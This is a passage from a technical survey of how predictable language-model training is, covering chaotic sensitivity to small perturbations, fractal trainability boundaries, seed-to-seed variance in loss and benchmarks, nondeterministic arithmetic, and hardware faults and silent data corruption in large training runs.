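The loss of Liu and colleagues' small model fell to 3.92 over the run and differed between copies by less than 0.06, even though a third of the top predictions changed. Those changes were concentrated where the model was nearly undecided between tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, a tiny shift can reverse their order while barely affecting the loss. Changes in benchmark answers also cancel out. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two choices per question, 28 of 200 answers changed but accuracy stayed at 56.0 percent, so 14 answers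 must have gone from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong. Generated text is much more sensitive to small differences, because one different token alters the context for everything after it.

The effect was weaker in OLMo-1B, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters that Liu and colleagues trained further from its released version. After 1,000 steps, 2.3 percent of top predictions and about a third of the generated texts had changed, and the loss differed by 0.0002. OLMo-1B was larger, but it had also already had far more training, so the comparison cannot show that larger models are less sensitive.

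Liu and colleagues also suppressed the sensitivity by damping the optimizer's updates during the most sensitive periods. This cut disagreement about the top token in the small model from 35.7 to 0.83 percent, but it raised the loss by 0.11, more than any of the differences they were suppressing.

### The boundary between success and failure

None of these runs diverged. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a small network millions of times to find out how sharply divergence depends on the settings. The network had 16 hidden neurons, 272 weights, and a separate learning rate for each of its two layers. Each pair of learning rates became one pixel in a picture, blue if the run converged and red if it diverged.

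The boundary between blue and red was fractal, so magnifying it kept revealing new detail. This continued over more than ten powers of ten in all six versions of the experiment. Near the boundary, two learning rates that agree to ten digits can therefore lead to opposite results. The boundaries had estimated dimensions between 1.17 and 1.98, compared with 1 for a smooth line and 2 for a filled area.

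Such boundaries can appear without a neural network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) found one when training a single parameter on a parabola with an added cosine ripple. In *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, Torkamandi (2025) found boundaries with fractal dimensions between 1.54 and 1.98 in a transformer with 95,973 parameters, trained on Shakespeare with the Adam optimizer. Some of that roughness may come from how Torkamandi defined failure. A run counted as failed unless, among other conditions, its loss fell below 40 percent of its starting value, so ordinary noise could change whether a run counted as failed even if its loss never diverged.

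These results matter for practical runs only if those runs are close to the boundary. Sohl-Dickstein writes that the best settings are typically near the edge of instability, which is a problem for automatic searches because they move toward that edge. But "near" might mean within a factor of two, and the fine structure matters only for settings in the fractal zone itself. Torkamandi's map contains a solid region of success, where small changes to the learning rates do not make the run fail. All ten Pythia-410M runs reached the last step, which suggests that their settings were well inside such a region. Sohl-Dickstein also points out that the boundary is smooth rather than fractal when the first layer's learning rate is very small, because training then reduces to linear regression.

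Both maps are of tiny networks, and neither shows how wide the tangled zone is for a frontier model. The exact shape of the boundary matters little to a developer who can stay away from it, but someone who needs the last bit of performance may have to go closer.

### Riddled basins

Even with a fractal boundary, most points are safely on one side or the other. Ly and Gong argue that training can be more sensitive to small differences than this, because its basins of attraction can be riddled. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to a particular destination, and it is riddled if every point in it has other points arbitrarily close by that lead somewhere else.

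Their smallest example is the network with two neurons and four weights described earlier:

$$f(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[v_1\tanh(\sqrt{2}\,w_1x)+v_2\tanh(\sqrt{2}\,w_2x)\Big]$$

They trained it on eight random data points with a learning rate of 2.5. If the two neurons start identical, they receive identical updates and stay identical, so the run never leaves the plane of weights where w₁ = w₂ and v₁ = v₂. The weights move chaotically within this plane. The larger of the two Lyapunov exponents in this plane is 0.156, so a small gap between two runs doubles every four or five steps.

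The exponents for leaving the plane are −0.0645 and −0.2047, so on average the plane attracts nearby runs. But over stretches of 32 steps, the first exponent was positive about a quarter of the time, so the plane sometimes repelled them. A run that seems to be settling there can leave and either diverge or end up in the other plane, where the neurons have opposite weights. Starting points that lead to such escapes are scattered throughout the basin.

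To measure the uncertainty, Ly and Gong trained 10,000 pairs of networks for each of several small differences ε between starting points, and counted the fraction f(ε) of pairs with different endings. The fraction followed a power law, f(ε) ∝ ε^φ, and φ, the uncertainty exponent, was 0.0126. With an ordinary smooth boundary φ is 1, so halving the error halves the uncertain fraction. Here the error has to shrink by a factor of

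$$2^{1/0.0126}\approx 2^{79.4}\approx 10^{23.9}$$

which is where the figure of almost 24 orders of magnitude comes from. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers adds almost nine decimal digits of precision, but by the same formula it would reduce the uncertain fraction by only about 22 percent.

Ly and Gong then tested a more realistic network, with 12,036 parameters, trained to recognize handwritten digits from a set in which half the labels were deliberately wrong. They defined its destination by which neurons in the last hidden layer shrank to zero, and found 1,772 destinations from one grid of starting points. The uncertainty exponent was 0.000, with an error of 0.002, so knowing the starting point more precisely did not make the destination easier to predict. Some runs' weights all shrank toward zero, and those networks did no better than guessing. The rest had an average test accuracy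 of 97.6 percent, give or take half a point, so their accuracy could be predicted very well without knowing the destination.

Even the destination was partly predictable. When Ly and Gong flipped single bits in one starting network, 60.7 percent of the altered copies reached the same destination. A forecaster could have given the odds of reaching it, but could not have known which copies would do so without training them.

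They even argue that where a run ends up is undecidable, so the only way to find out is to follow the run to its end. One of their runs stayed near its plane for about 94,000 steps before it suddenly diverged. But their argument assumes unlimited training time and infinitely precise weights, which real runs don't have.

In the four-weight model, riddling appeared only at high learning rates. In the larger network, it occurred at the learning rate that gave the best accuracy, so Ly and Gong suspect a trade-off between reproducibility and performance. Liu and colleagues' damping experiment fits that suspicion, because damping made runs more reproducible but somewhat increased the loss. How much accuracy varies from run to run matters more to a developer than which neurons vanish, and Ly and Gong acknowledge that riddling does not predict that variation.

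### What remains predictable

Chaos makes only one of the five prediction targets, the exact weights, unpredictable, at least for anyone who cannot control every bit of the computation. Experiments do not solve this problem, because completing one run does not reveal the weights of the next run with the same recipe.

Some particular behaviors are harder to predict than others. The exact wording of a long answer is nearly impossible to predict, and so is the model's answer to any question where its top choices have nearly equal probability. But even at the most sensitive checkpoint Liu and colleagues tested, 84 percent of benchmark answers stayed the same. None of these experiments tested whether a broad tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests, is equally stable.

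Benchmark scores and the final loss can still be predicted, within a margin that depends on how much they vary between runs. For the loss, that margin was small in every experiment here that measured it in successful runs. Whether a run succeeds depends on its settings. Near the boundary between settings that work and settings that fail, no realistic precision would be enough to predict the outcome, but these results give no reason to expect a tiny difference to make a run fail well inside the stable region.

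## Differences between runs that vary only in the random seed

A tiny change during training can give a network quite different final weights, but the spread in measured results matters more to someone comparing two recipes. Researchers usually measure this spread by training the same recipe several times with different seeds and calculating the standard deviation of the results. The spread determines the noise floor, which is the smallest difference between two recipes that researchers can distinguish from chance in an experiment. The noise floor is low for loss, higher for most benchmarks, and varies widely from one particular behavior to another.

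### Loss

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained a 300-million-parameter language model 15 times on the same 200 million tokens of web text, making 16 passes over the text in each run. They varied only the initial parameters in five runs, only the data order in another five, and both in the remaining five.

| What varied | Standard deviation of the final loss |
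|---|---|
| Initial parameters and data order | 0.0082 |
| Initial parameters only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

According to their fitted scaling law, a model of this size reaches a loss of about 3.6, so the standard deviation is roughly 0.2 percent of the loss. The same formula predicts that doubling the model's size would lower the loss by about 0.09, more than ten times the standard deviation. An improvement that large is easy to distinguish from seed variation, but many proposed improvements to a training recipe are much smaller.

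Either source of randomness alone produces nearly the full spread, much as a one-bit change did in Summers and Dinneen's image networks. If the two sources had separate effects that added up, varying both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. However, five runs give only a rough estimate. If final losses follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation behind the 0.0082 could be anywhere from about 0.005 to 0.024, so the table does not show which source matters more.

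Models with nearly equal losses can still have learned different things. When Kim and colleagues averaged the outputs of three models that differed only in seed, the combined loss was below 3.43, their estimate of the loss a single infinitely large model could reach. Averaging outputs helps this much only if the models make different mistakes. Averaging the weights of separately trained models, rather than their outputs, gave close to random performance on benchmarks, as one would expect if each run ends in a different low-loss region.

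Seed noise also affects forecasts. When Kim and colleagues repeated their scaling-law fits with three seeds, the estimated limits changed by up to 0.02, more than twice the standard deviation of a single run's loss.

All these figures are from stable runs. At learning rates close to the edge of stability, some runs never fully recover from loss spikes, and the spread between seeds is much larger.

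### The course of training

In the fifty small runs that van der Wal and colleagues analyzed, the seed also made little difference to when a model learned things. At every model size, accuracy started to improve after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The models' internal representations of grammar and meaning improved quickly until about step 10,000. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy fell at every size except the largest, 410 million parameters, and it fell most in the smallest models. Someone who had watched one run at a given size could have forecast this decline in another run of the same size.

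Agreement between seeds on individual answers, however, peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to its final level by step 10,000 as the models learned more. One plausible reason for the higher early agreement is that language models rely mainly on word frequencies early in training, and those are nearly the same whatever the order of the data.

Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs had loss spikes, and these were the only outliers in accuracy. With so few runs, the true rate of such outliers at that size could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 percent. Each of the four smaller sizes had no outliers in ten runs, but that is still compatible with a true rate of about one in four.

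### Benchmark scores

Published benchmark results seem to conflict. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with eight seeds. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, and by up to 9 points on FDA and 8 on SWDE, which test retrieving facts from a document. The variation was still large when he fixed the data order and changed only the initial parameters. He concludes that a 2-point gain at this scale is often luck.

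In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds. The three runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over ten benchmarks.

The two experiments differed in many ways:

| | Allen-Zhu | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.3 billion | 3 billion |
| Training tokens | 100 billion | 21 billion |
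| Tokens per batch | 0.2 million | 2.1 million |
| Seeds | 8 | 3 |
| Scores | From single models | Averaged over six checkpoints per run |
| Spread on LAMBADA | Up to 4 points | 1.3 points |

Part of the gap on LAMBADA comes from the number of seeds, because the best and worst of eight runs are usually further apart than the best and worst of three. If scores are normally distributed, the expected distance between the best and worst run is 2.8 standard deviations for eight runs and 1.7 for three. If the 4 points are the distance between the best and worst run, the standard deviations are about 1.4 and 0.8 points, which still differ, but by less than a factor of two.

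Yamaguchi and colleagues think their larger batches helped because averaging the gradient over more text makes each update less noisy. Averaging the scores over six checkpoints must have helped too. The two experiments also differed in model size, data and length of training, so we cannot tell from them how much each factor contributed.

The choice of benchmark matters at least as much. In Allen-Zhu's runs, the loss and the scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text, were fairly stable, but the scores on FDA and SWDE were not. In the other experiment, the three models with similar averages scored between 79.7 and 81.3 on BLiMP, a grammar test, but between 72.4 and 79.3 on its questions about quantifiers such as "every" and "no". An average over many benchmarks varies less because some of the differences cancel out.

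Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether a model learns better if it first trains briefly on artificial sequences of nested brackets. They used twelve combinations of model size and training data, and compared the effect at the last checkpoint with the average effect over six checkpoints. The two estimates always had the same sign for the benchmark average, but they had opposite signs for BLiMP in half the cases. One 500-million-parameter model seemed to gain 2.9 points at the last checkpoint, but lost 0.3 points on average across the six.

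Checkpoints from one run share most of their training, so they are not independent repeats. Averaging over them smooths out short-lived fluctuations. But if the whole run was lucky, all its later checkpoints may be better than is typical for that setup, and researchers can only detect this by training again with different seeds.

### Harmless variance

Test scores can vary between runs even when no run produced a better model. The machine learning researcher Keller Jordan has argued that much of this variance is harmless. A test set is a limited sample of questions, so models that are equally good over all possible questions could still score differently on it.

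Suppose a fraction pᵢ of runs answer question i correctly, and luck on one question is independent of luck on the others. The standard deviation of the score on N questions is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{2N}}$$

where d is the average fraction of questions that one of two runs gets right and the other gets wrong. The two sides are equal because two runs differ in this way on question i with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

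Summers and Dinneen's image networks provide a check. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.7 percent of 10,000 test pictures. Using that figure as d gives a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, compared with the measured 0.26. The true d is a little smaller, because two networks can disagree and both be wrong. Luck on individual pictures could therefore explain most of the spread. A developer who trained a hundred of these networks and kept the one with the best test score would be selecting mostly for luck, and would probably see little of that network's advantage on new pictures.

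This kind of variance still matters to someone who wants to know how a model will answer one particular question. It also adds noise to comparisons between training recipes, though a longer test reduces that noise. The argument assumes that chance affects each answer independently. If changing the seed shifts many answers in the same direction, the models differ in ability or behavior, and a longer test will not remove the difference.

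### After post-training

The clearest example of answers shifting together comes from fine-tuning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned large language models to reason in Greek for Sophea AI, the company that released the resulting models. For several weeks they treated disappointing scores as a problem with their training data, and they built five more datasets to fix it. Then they trained one configuration three times on the same 59,107 examples, changing only the seed:

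| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Greek share of the reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 100% |

The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or recipe measured in the study. The three runs repeated only the fine-tuning, starting from the same pretrained model, so they shared nearly all their training. Yet their scores were much further apart than those of the 3-billion-parameter models that Yamaguchi and colleagues trained from scratch.

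Chance variation that is independent across questions cannot easily explain a standard deviation of 4.4 points. On a test of 1,000 equally weighted questions, it would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points. This bound is approximate because the actual scoring gives some questions more weight. Answers to different questions also changed together. In one configuration, a new seed cut the share of true statements that the model labeled "true" from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, because the model answered "unknown" instead.

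Two columns of the table are somewhat relevant to safety. Developers need models to follow instructions, and the share of answers that ignored the requested format ranged from 3 to 41 percent between seeds. People who monitor a model need to be able to read its reasoning, and the language of the reasoning did not change. The reasoning in every training example was in Greek, so behavior that training pushes consistently in one direction may vary less between seeds, though this is a guess from one experiment with three runs. Neither column measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests or deceives its users, and those behaviors could vary as much as the format did or as little as the language.

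Van der Wal and colleagues found that scores on gender bias tests varied widely between seeds in their pretrained models. They suspected that the tests were unreliable, partly because some were small, and that the models' actual biases differed less than the scores did.

### Abilities that only some runs learn

Two of the three Greek runs scored about 76 and the other scored 69. Kirouane and Petrocheilos think this looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter, though three runs are far too few to be sure. Results that fall into two separate clusters have a bimodal distribution.

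Rosie Zhao and colleagues found that when an ability seems to emerge suddenly as models grow, scores on it can be bimodal across seeds. Suppose, for example, that in each run the model either learns a task and scores 90, or fails and scores 10. The chance of learning it rises steadily over five model sizes, from 10 percent to 30, 50, 70 and 90. A researcher who trains one model of each size might get scores of 10, 10, 90, 90 and 90, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. With other seeds, the jump might come at the second or fourth size. The average over many seeds would rise smoothly, from 18 to 34, 50, 66 and 82.

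This makes a sudden improvement easier to forecast in one way, because the chance of success may follow a smooth trend even when single runs do not. But the forecast for any one run is only a probability. At the third size in the example, the average score is 50, but no model scores near 50. A developer who can train only one model at that size will get either a success or a failure, and cannot predict which even if they know the odds precisely.

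Rare failures also take many runs to detect. If one run in five fails, it takes 14 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Researchers who train with only three or five seeds can easily miss the problem and conclude that a recipe is very stable.

Allen-Zhu suggests that some of this unpredictability arises when the training data contain too few examples of intermediate difficulty. A model that sees one-step and three-step reasoning problems but no two-step ones, for example, may learn the harder task only after very long exposure, and whether it does depends heavily on chance. If he is right, better data could reduce the variance between runs.

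### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher trains each of two recipes n times, and the results of each recipe have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is σ√(2/n). A common rule of thumb is to trust a difference Δ if it is at least two standard errors, which requires

$$n \geq \frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For the 300-million-parameter model, σ is about 0.0082. Separating two recipes that differ by 0.005 in loss requires n to be at least 8 × 0.0082² / 0.005² = 21.5, so the researcher needs 22 runs of each recipe, or 44 in total. Detecting half that difference would take four times as many runs.

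| Runs of each recipe | Noise floor for the loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.010 |
| 22 | 0.005 |
| 538 | 0.001 |

Even 22 runs may not be enough, because if the true difference is exactly 0.005, the measured difference will fall below two standard errors about half the time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a stricter formula, which gives a 90 percent chance of detecting a real difference and requires 57 runs of each recipe in this example. In their own experiments, confirming the largest effect required about 11 runs per configuration and confirming a smaller one required about 40, both more than they could run.

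The figure of 22 also depends on an estimate of σ from only five runs. As σ increases from about 0.005 to 0.024, the plausible range given earlier, the number of runs needed rises from 8 to nearly 180. Researchers have to spend compute to measure the noise floor reliably.

All 44 runs are feasible at this model size because together they would take about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP (at six FLOP per parameter per token), roughly a third of the compute for one Pythia-410M run. Nobody can train a frontier model 44 times, so developers have to make most small comparisons on small models and hope that the results carry over to larger ones.

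The formula is the same for every researcher, but a better researcher can reduce the number of runs needed by testing ideas with larger effects or by designing the comparison so that σ is smaller.

One such design pairs the seeds. The researcher trains both recipes with seed 1, then both with seed 2, and so on, and measures the difference within each pair. If the two results in a pair have a correlation of ρ, the number of runs needed for a given precision is multiplied by 1 − ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, 11 pairs would give the same precision as 22 unpaired runs of each recipe.

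Pairing runs by seed can help only so much, because training is sensitive enough that even a small difference between recipes may send two runs with the same seed in different directions. Kim and colleagues found that fixing the initial parameters reduced the standard deviation only from 0.0082 to 0.0072, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23. At that correlation, sharing initial parameters would reduce the number of runs needed for each recipe from 22 to roughly 17, but the estimate comes from so few runs that the true reduction could be zero.

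In experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues, average scores without bracket training varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, but bracket training raised them by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Three pairs are too few to show that pairing the runs made the gains so consistent.

A less noisy metric can save more runs. If it halves σ without shrinking Δ, the number needed falls from 22 to 6. That number depends on the ratio of σ to Δ, which can differ greatly between benchmarks. The bracket training raised HellaSwag scores by 3.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between seeds. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the gain was 0.7 points with a standard deviation of 1.0. If those estimates are right, one pair of runs would be enough to see the effect on HellaSwag, but OpenBookQA would require nine pairs.

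But the smoothest metric may not measure what the researcher cares about. Allen-Zhu warns that some architectures reach a low loss early by memorizing quickly, yet do poorly on complex reasoning. A direct test of reasoning can also be uninformative if the models are too weak for it. All his 1.3-billion-parameter models scored between 30 and 36 percent on questions that required combining two facts. Guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33 percent, so more seeds would only have given a more precise estimate of chance performance.

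Allen-Zhu's solution was to train small models on artificial tasks that each isolate one skill, such as following a chain of links through a shuffled list. On these tasks, standard transformers could follow chains two to four times as long as several faster alternative architectures could. An effect that large can be distinguished from seed noise without dozens of runs. He reports that preliminary results from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text, closely match his small-scale results.

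## Hardware faults and numerical nondeterminism

Two runs with the same code, data and seed can still end with different weights. One reason is that chips can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Another is faulty hardware, which usually stops a run but occasionally corrupts it without an error message. Both bear on premise 2, that the outcome depends on details nobody can know or control in advance. Engineers can control the rounding almost completely, often with a modest slowdown, but they cannot know in advance which chip will fail.

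### Why the order of addition matters

Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The bfloat16 format, which is common in training, keeps eight binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 256, but only the even ones between 256 and 512. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Adding 1,024 ones in sequence never gets past 256, but adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, gives 1,024.

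Chips usually keep running totals in a format with 24 binary digits, which makes rounding errors much smaller but does not remove them. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸, which comes to 0 in that format. Subtracting first, as in (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶, gives the right answer, 10⁻⁶.

Training involves a huge number of long sums, which chips split into parts and compute in parallel. Qiang and colleagues describe how this makes the order of addition vary in FlashAttention, widely used software for the attention layers of a transformer. During the gradient computation, many units on one chip compute parts of the same total, and each unit adds its part as soon as it finishes, so tiny differences in timing change the order.

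*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao et al., 2026) describes other causes. Software often chooses between several versions of an operation, sometimes by timing them, and the versions add numbers in different orders. Changing the number of chips also changes where each sum is split. When an 8-billion-parameter model was spread over four chips instead of two, some of its next-token predictions changed before any training. Eighteen times as many changed in a 4-bit number format as in bfloat16. Repeating the two-chip run gave identical results.

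Such differences can be as small as the one-bit changes that Summers and Dinneen made, and training amplifies them in the same way.

Rounding also affects trained models. At a temperature of zero, a model always chooses its most probable next token, but the same question can get different answers. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced this mainly to server load, in a post that Willison quotes. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests varies with demand. LMSYS explains in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) that this number affects how the chip splits its sums, which changes how they are rounded.

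In the company's test, the model Qwen3-235B answered one question 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's forum. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued one way and 8 another, as Chugh notes in *Batch-Invariant Kernels*. The company then wrote operations that add numbers in the same order however many requests arrive together, and all 1,000 answers became identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the new operations increased the time from 26 seconds to 42. Without such operations, even someone who has a model's exact weights can't be sure what it will answer.

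### Making a run repeatable

A run repeats bit for bit only if the seed, the data order and the order of every addition stay the same. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's engineers make runs repeatable on single servers by turning off FlashAttention's optimizations, forcing a mathematics library to use deterministic algorithms, and disabling the library's automatic choice between versions.

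A single overlooked operation can make a computation impossible to reproduce exactly. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports a case in which a repeated language model computation matched the original at only 30 percent of positions. The deterministic mode of PyTorch, the standard training software, did not help. The cause was one attention routine in an Nvidia library. Disabling it made every position match without slowing the program.

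Repeating a run on different hardware is harder. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, explain that chips differ in whether they round once or twice when computing a × b + c, whether they treat extremely small numbers as zero, and which random numbers they generate from the same seed. The team wrote replacements for all these operations and used them to train a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can repeat any step of that run on ordinary hardware, including Apple computers, and check that every bit matches. Software updates are another obstacle. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that major library updates changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent.

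How much deterministic training slows a run depends on how much has to match. For repeats on the same setup, Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of 2 percent for Megatron Core, Nvidia's training software. Attention used to account for much of the slowdown. Qiang and colleagues found that FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode cut the speed of its gradient computation by up to 37.9 percent. With the newer method in *FoldAttention* (2026), a full training step of a 1-billion-parameter model came within 0.5 percent of the speed of nondeterministic software.

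Matching results across different hardware slows computation more. Rhyner and colleagues' method gives identical 4-bit training on Nvidia and AMD chips, but in their larger tests it made each step 12 to 60 percent slower. Donaghy and colleagues' software was five to seven times slower than optimized PyTorch.

Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, write that companies increasingly treat deterministic training as standard practice. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a run on tens of thousands of chips in which repeating any step gave exactly the same loss. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports deterministic operations throughout training and inference with minimal slowdown.

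In reinforcement learning, rounding differences may also make the model worse. One program typically generates the answers and another computes the updates. If they round differently, the second program assigns the answers slightly different probabilities from those the first program used. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, a 1.7-billion-parameter model earned higher rewards over 100 steps when the two programs matched exactly. Though this was only one short experiment, it suggests that a persistent mismatch can do more harm than random rounding noise.

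### Faults that stop a run

In most large runs, every chip waits for all the others at each step, so one failure stops the whole job. If chips fail independently and each fails on average once every M₁ hours, the mean time between interruptions for N chips is

$$M_N = \frac{M_1}{N}$$

The best-known example of failures during training is Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in 2024. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) reports 419 failures in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, or one every 3.1 hours. With 100,000 equally reliable chips, there would be one about every half hour.

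Two years later, Salpekar and colleagues estimate that Meta would have a failure every 18 minutes at that scale. They also report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 chips. *Chameleon* (2025) cites an older case, in which Meta had about 110 faults in two months while training OPT-175B on 992 chips. The table converts these figures to a common scale, assuming eight chips per server in the 32,000-chip job.

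| Run | Time between interruptions | Chip-years per interruption | Scaled to 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 992 chips | 13 hours | 1.5 | 8 minutes |
| Llama 3 405B, 16,000 chips | 3.1 hours | 5.6 | 30 minutes |
| Meta, 32,000 chips | 2.6 hours | 9.5 | 50 minutes |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 chips | 18 minutes | 3.4 | 18 minutes |

The first three rows suggest that clusters have become more reliable per chip, though the sources may not count faults in the same way. Meta's estimate for 100,000 chips is nearly three times worse than the formula predicts from its 32,000-chip job. Newer hardware or the extra network links between buildings might explain the gap. The formula is therefore only a rough guide for much larger clusters.

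After a failure, engineers or automatic systems replace the broken part and restart from the latest checkpoint. Saving checkpoints often wastes time on saving, while saving them rarely loses more work at each failure. If a save takes c seconds and happens every T seconds, the fraction of time lost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{T}{2M_N}$$

which is smallest when T = √(2cM_N). Foreman measured a delay of 23.6 seconds for saving a 20-billion-parameter model. At Llama 3's failure rate, the best interval would be about 12 minutes, with a loss of 6.5 percent. Saving in the background cut the delay to 5.4 seconds, which would reduce the loss to about 3 percent. Restarting takes additional time.

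At 100,000 chips, restarting becomes the main problem. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarts took up to 10 minutes, which would leave only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent, for training. They divided the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops, and that group later copies the current weights from a healthy one. This raised the share of time spent training to 80 percent. For the 32,000-chip job, the share was 95 to 97 percent without such groups.

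The total delay is fairly predictable, even though nobody can predict when a particular chip will fail. If failures are independent and the expected number is 419, the standard deviation is √419, or about 20, which is 5 percent of the expected number. The true spread is probably wider because one bad server can cause several interruptions.

An ordinary interruption also leaves the expected loss of a training run unchanged. Donaghy and colleagues' run restarted six times, and because it was deterministic, they could check that the repeated steps matched the originals exactly. A nondeterministic run resumes on a slightly different path, much as if its weights had been changed slightly, so its final weights will differ from those of an uninterrupted run.

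Meta's group method is a partial exception. When one group fails, the healthy groups continue without it, so each failure changes how much data goes into the next updates. In tests on 256 chips, Salpekar and colleagues found some extra variation during training but no significant effect on the finished model. But repeating such a run exactly would also require reproducing the failures.

### Faults that do not stop a run

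Silent data corruption is harder to deal with because the chip returns a wrong number and training continues. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed tests for such errors. They paired each one with a healthy server and trained identical models on both. The software was deterministic and all the healthy servers gave exactly the same results, so any difference between paired servers had to come from the fault.

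They began by checking each attention and feed-forward block, replacing any wrong outputs with the correct ones so that errors could not accumulate. On the worst server, 2.9 percent of attention outputs were wrong, while three servers had no errors in this test. Some wrong values were off by a factor of hundreds or more. Next, they let errors accumulate within a training step but corrected the weights after it. The gradient error never exceeded 5.1 percent of the gradient's size.

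Finally, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 2,500 steps without corrections. On every faulty server, the loss was almost identical to the healthy server's, but the weights drifted away from the healthy server's weights. One server made no errors until about step 450, after which its weights drifted about as fast as those on most of the others. Servers with very different error rates had similar rates of drift, so it seems that the fault starts the drift and training then amplifies it, as one would expect from the one-bit experiments.

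Fine-tuning was riskier. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most faulty servers produced models with normal accuracy, whose answers differed from those of the healthy server's model no more than a change of seed would cause. But on CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test, one server had a loss spike near the end of training, and its model scored zero, compared with 90.8 percent for the healthy server's model. The same server produced normal models for other tests. On some servers, spikes came earlier and training recovered.

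These experiments ran each model entirely on one faulty server. In a large run, most servers are healthy, which dilutes many errors. If one of 2,000 servers had a gradient error of 5.1 percent, the average over all of them would be off by about 0.003 percent. Dilution may not help when the wrong value is enormous or when the fault corrupts stored weights directly. In one case at Meta, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. Ma and colleagues also note that their runs may have been too short or their models too small to show loss spikes in pretraining.

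Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, ran a controlled study of models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They observed brief loss spikes, lasting changes in the weights, and invalid values that spread through the computation. They also developed a method that flags suspicious updates, and repeating the latest step after a flag largely prevented the damage.

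Detected cases of silent corruption are uncommon but regular at large scale. Ma and colleagues cite six interruptions from silent corruption during 54 days of Llama 3 training, or one every nine days. They also cite Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. In Meta's 32,000-chip job, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 of 678 interruptions, all of which engineers traced to seven servers. At that job's interruption rate, 678 interruptions would take about 74 days, which implies that a new bad server appeared roughly every ten days. These figures exclude undetected faults, whose number is unknown.

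Meta's engineers took from several hours to several days to find a faulty server. They now run the same short deterministic training job on many servers and look for any whose checkpoint differs. Google used spare machines to scan for errors, and it reran suspicious computations exactly. The LongCat-Flash developers run checks when chips would otherwise be idle.

Checks that take less compute may miss most faults. Ma and colleagues added checksums to matrix multiplications, but these regularly flagged errors on only one faulty server. Monitoring can also hide a fault, because it reduces the load on the chip and some errors seem to appear only under heavy load.

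For a forecaster, silent corruption mostly adds a small chance of a bad result. The faults that are hardest to notice usually change the weights without changing the loss, so they matter little to a loss forecast. It is less clear whether they can change a particular behavior without changing the loss, because Ma and colleagues tested only accuracy and agreement on multiple-choice questions.

### Repeatable but not predictable

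Deterministic training makes problems much easier to diagnose. If a loss spike disappears when engineers repeat the same steps on other machines, they can suspect the hardware. If it returns exactly, the cause is more likely to be the data, the software or a setting such as low-precision arithmetic, which can make training unstable.

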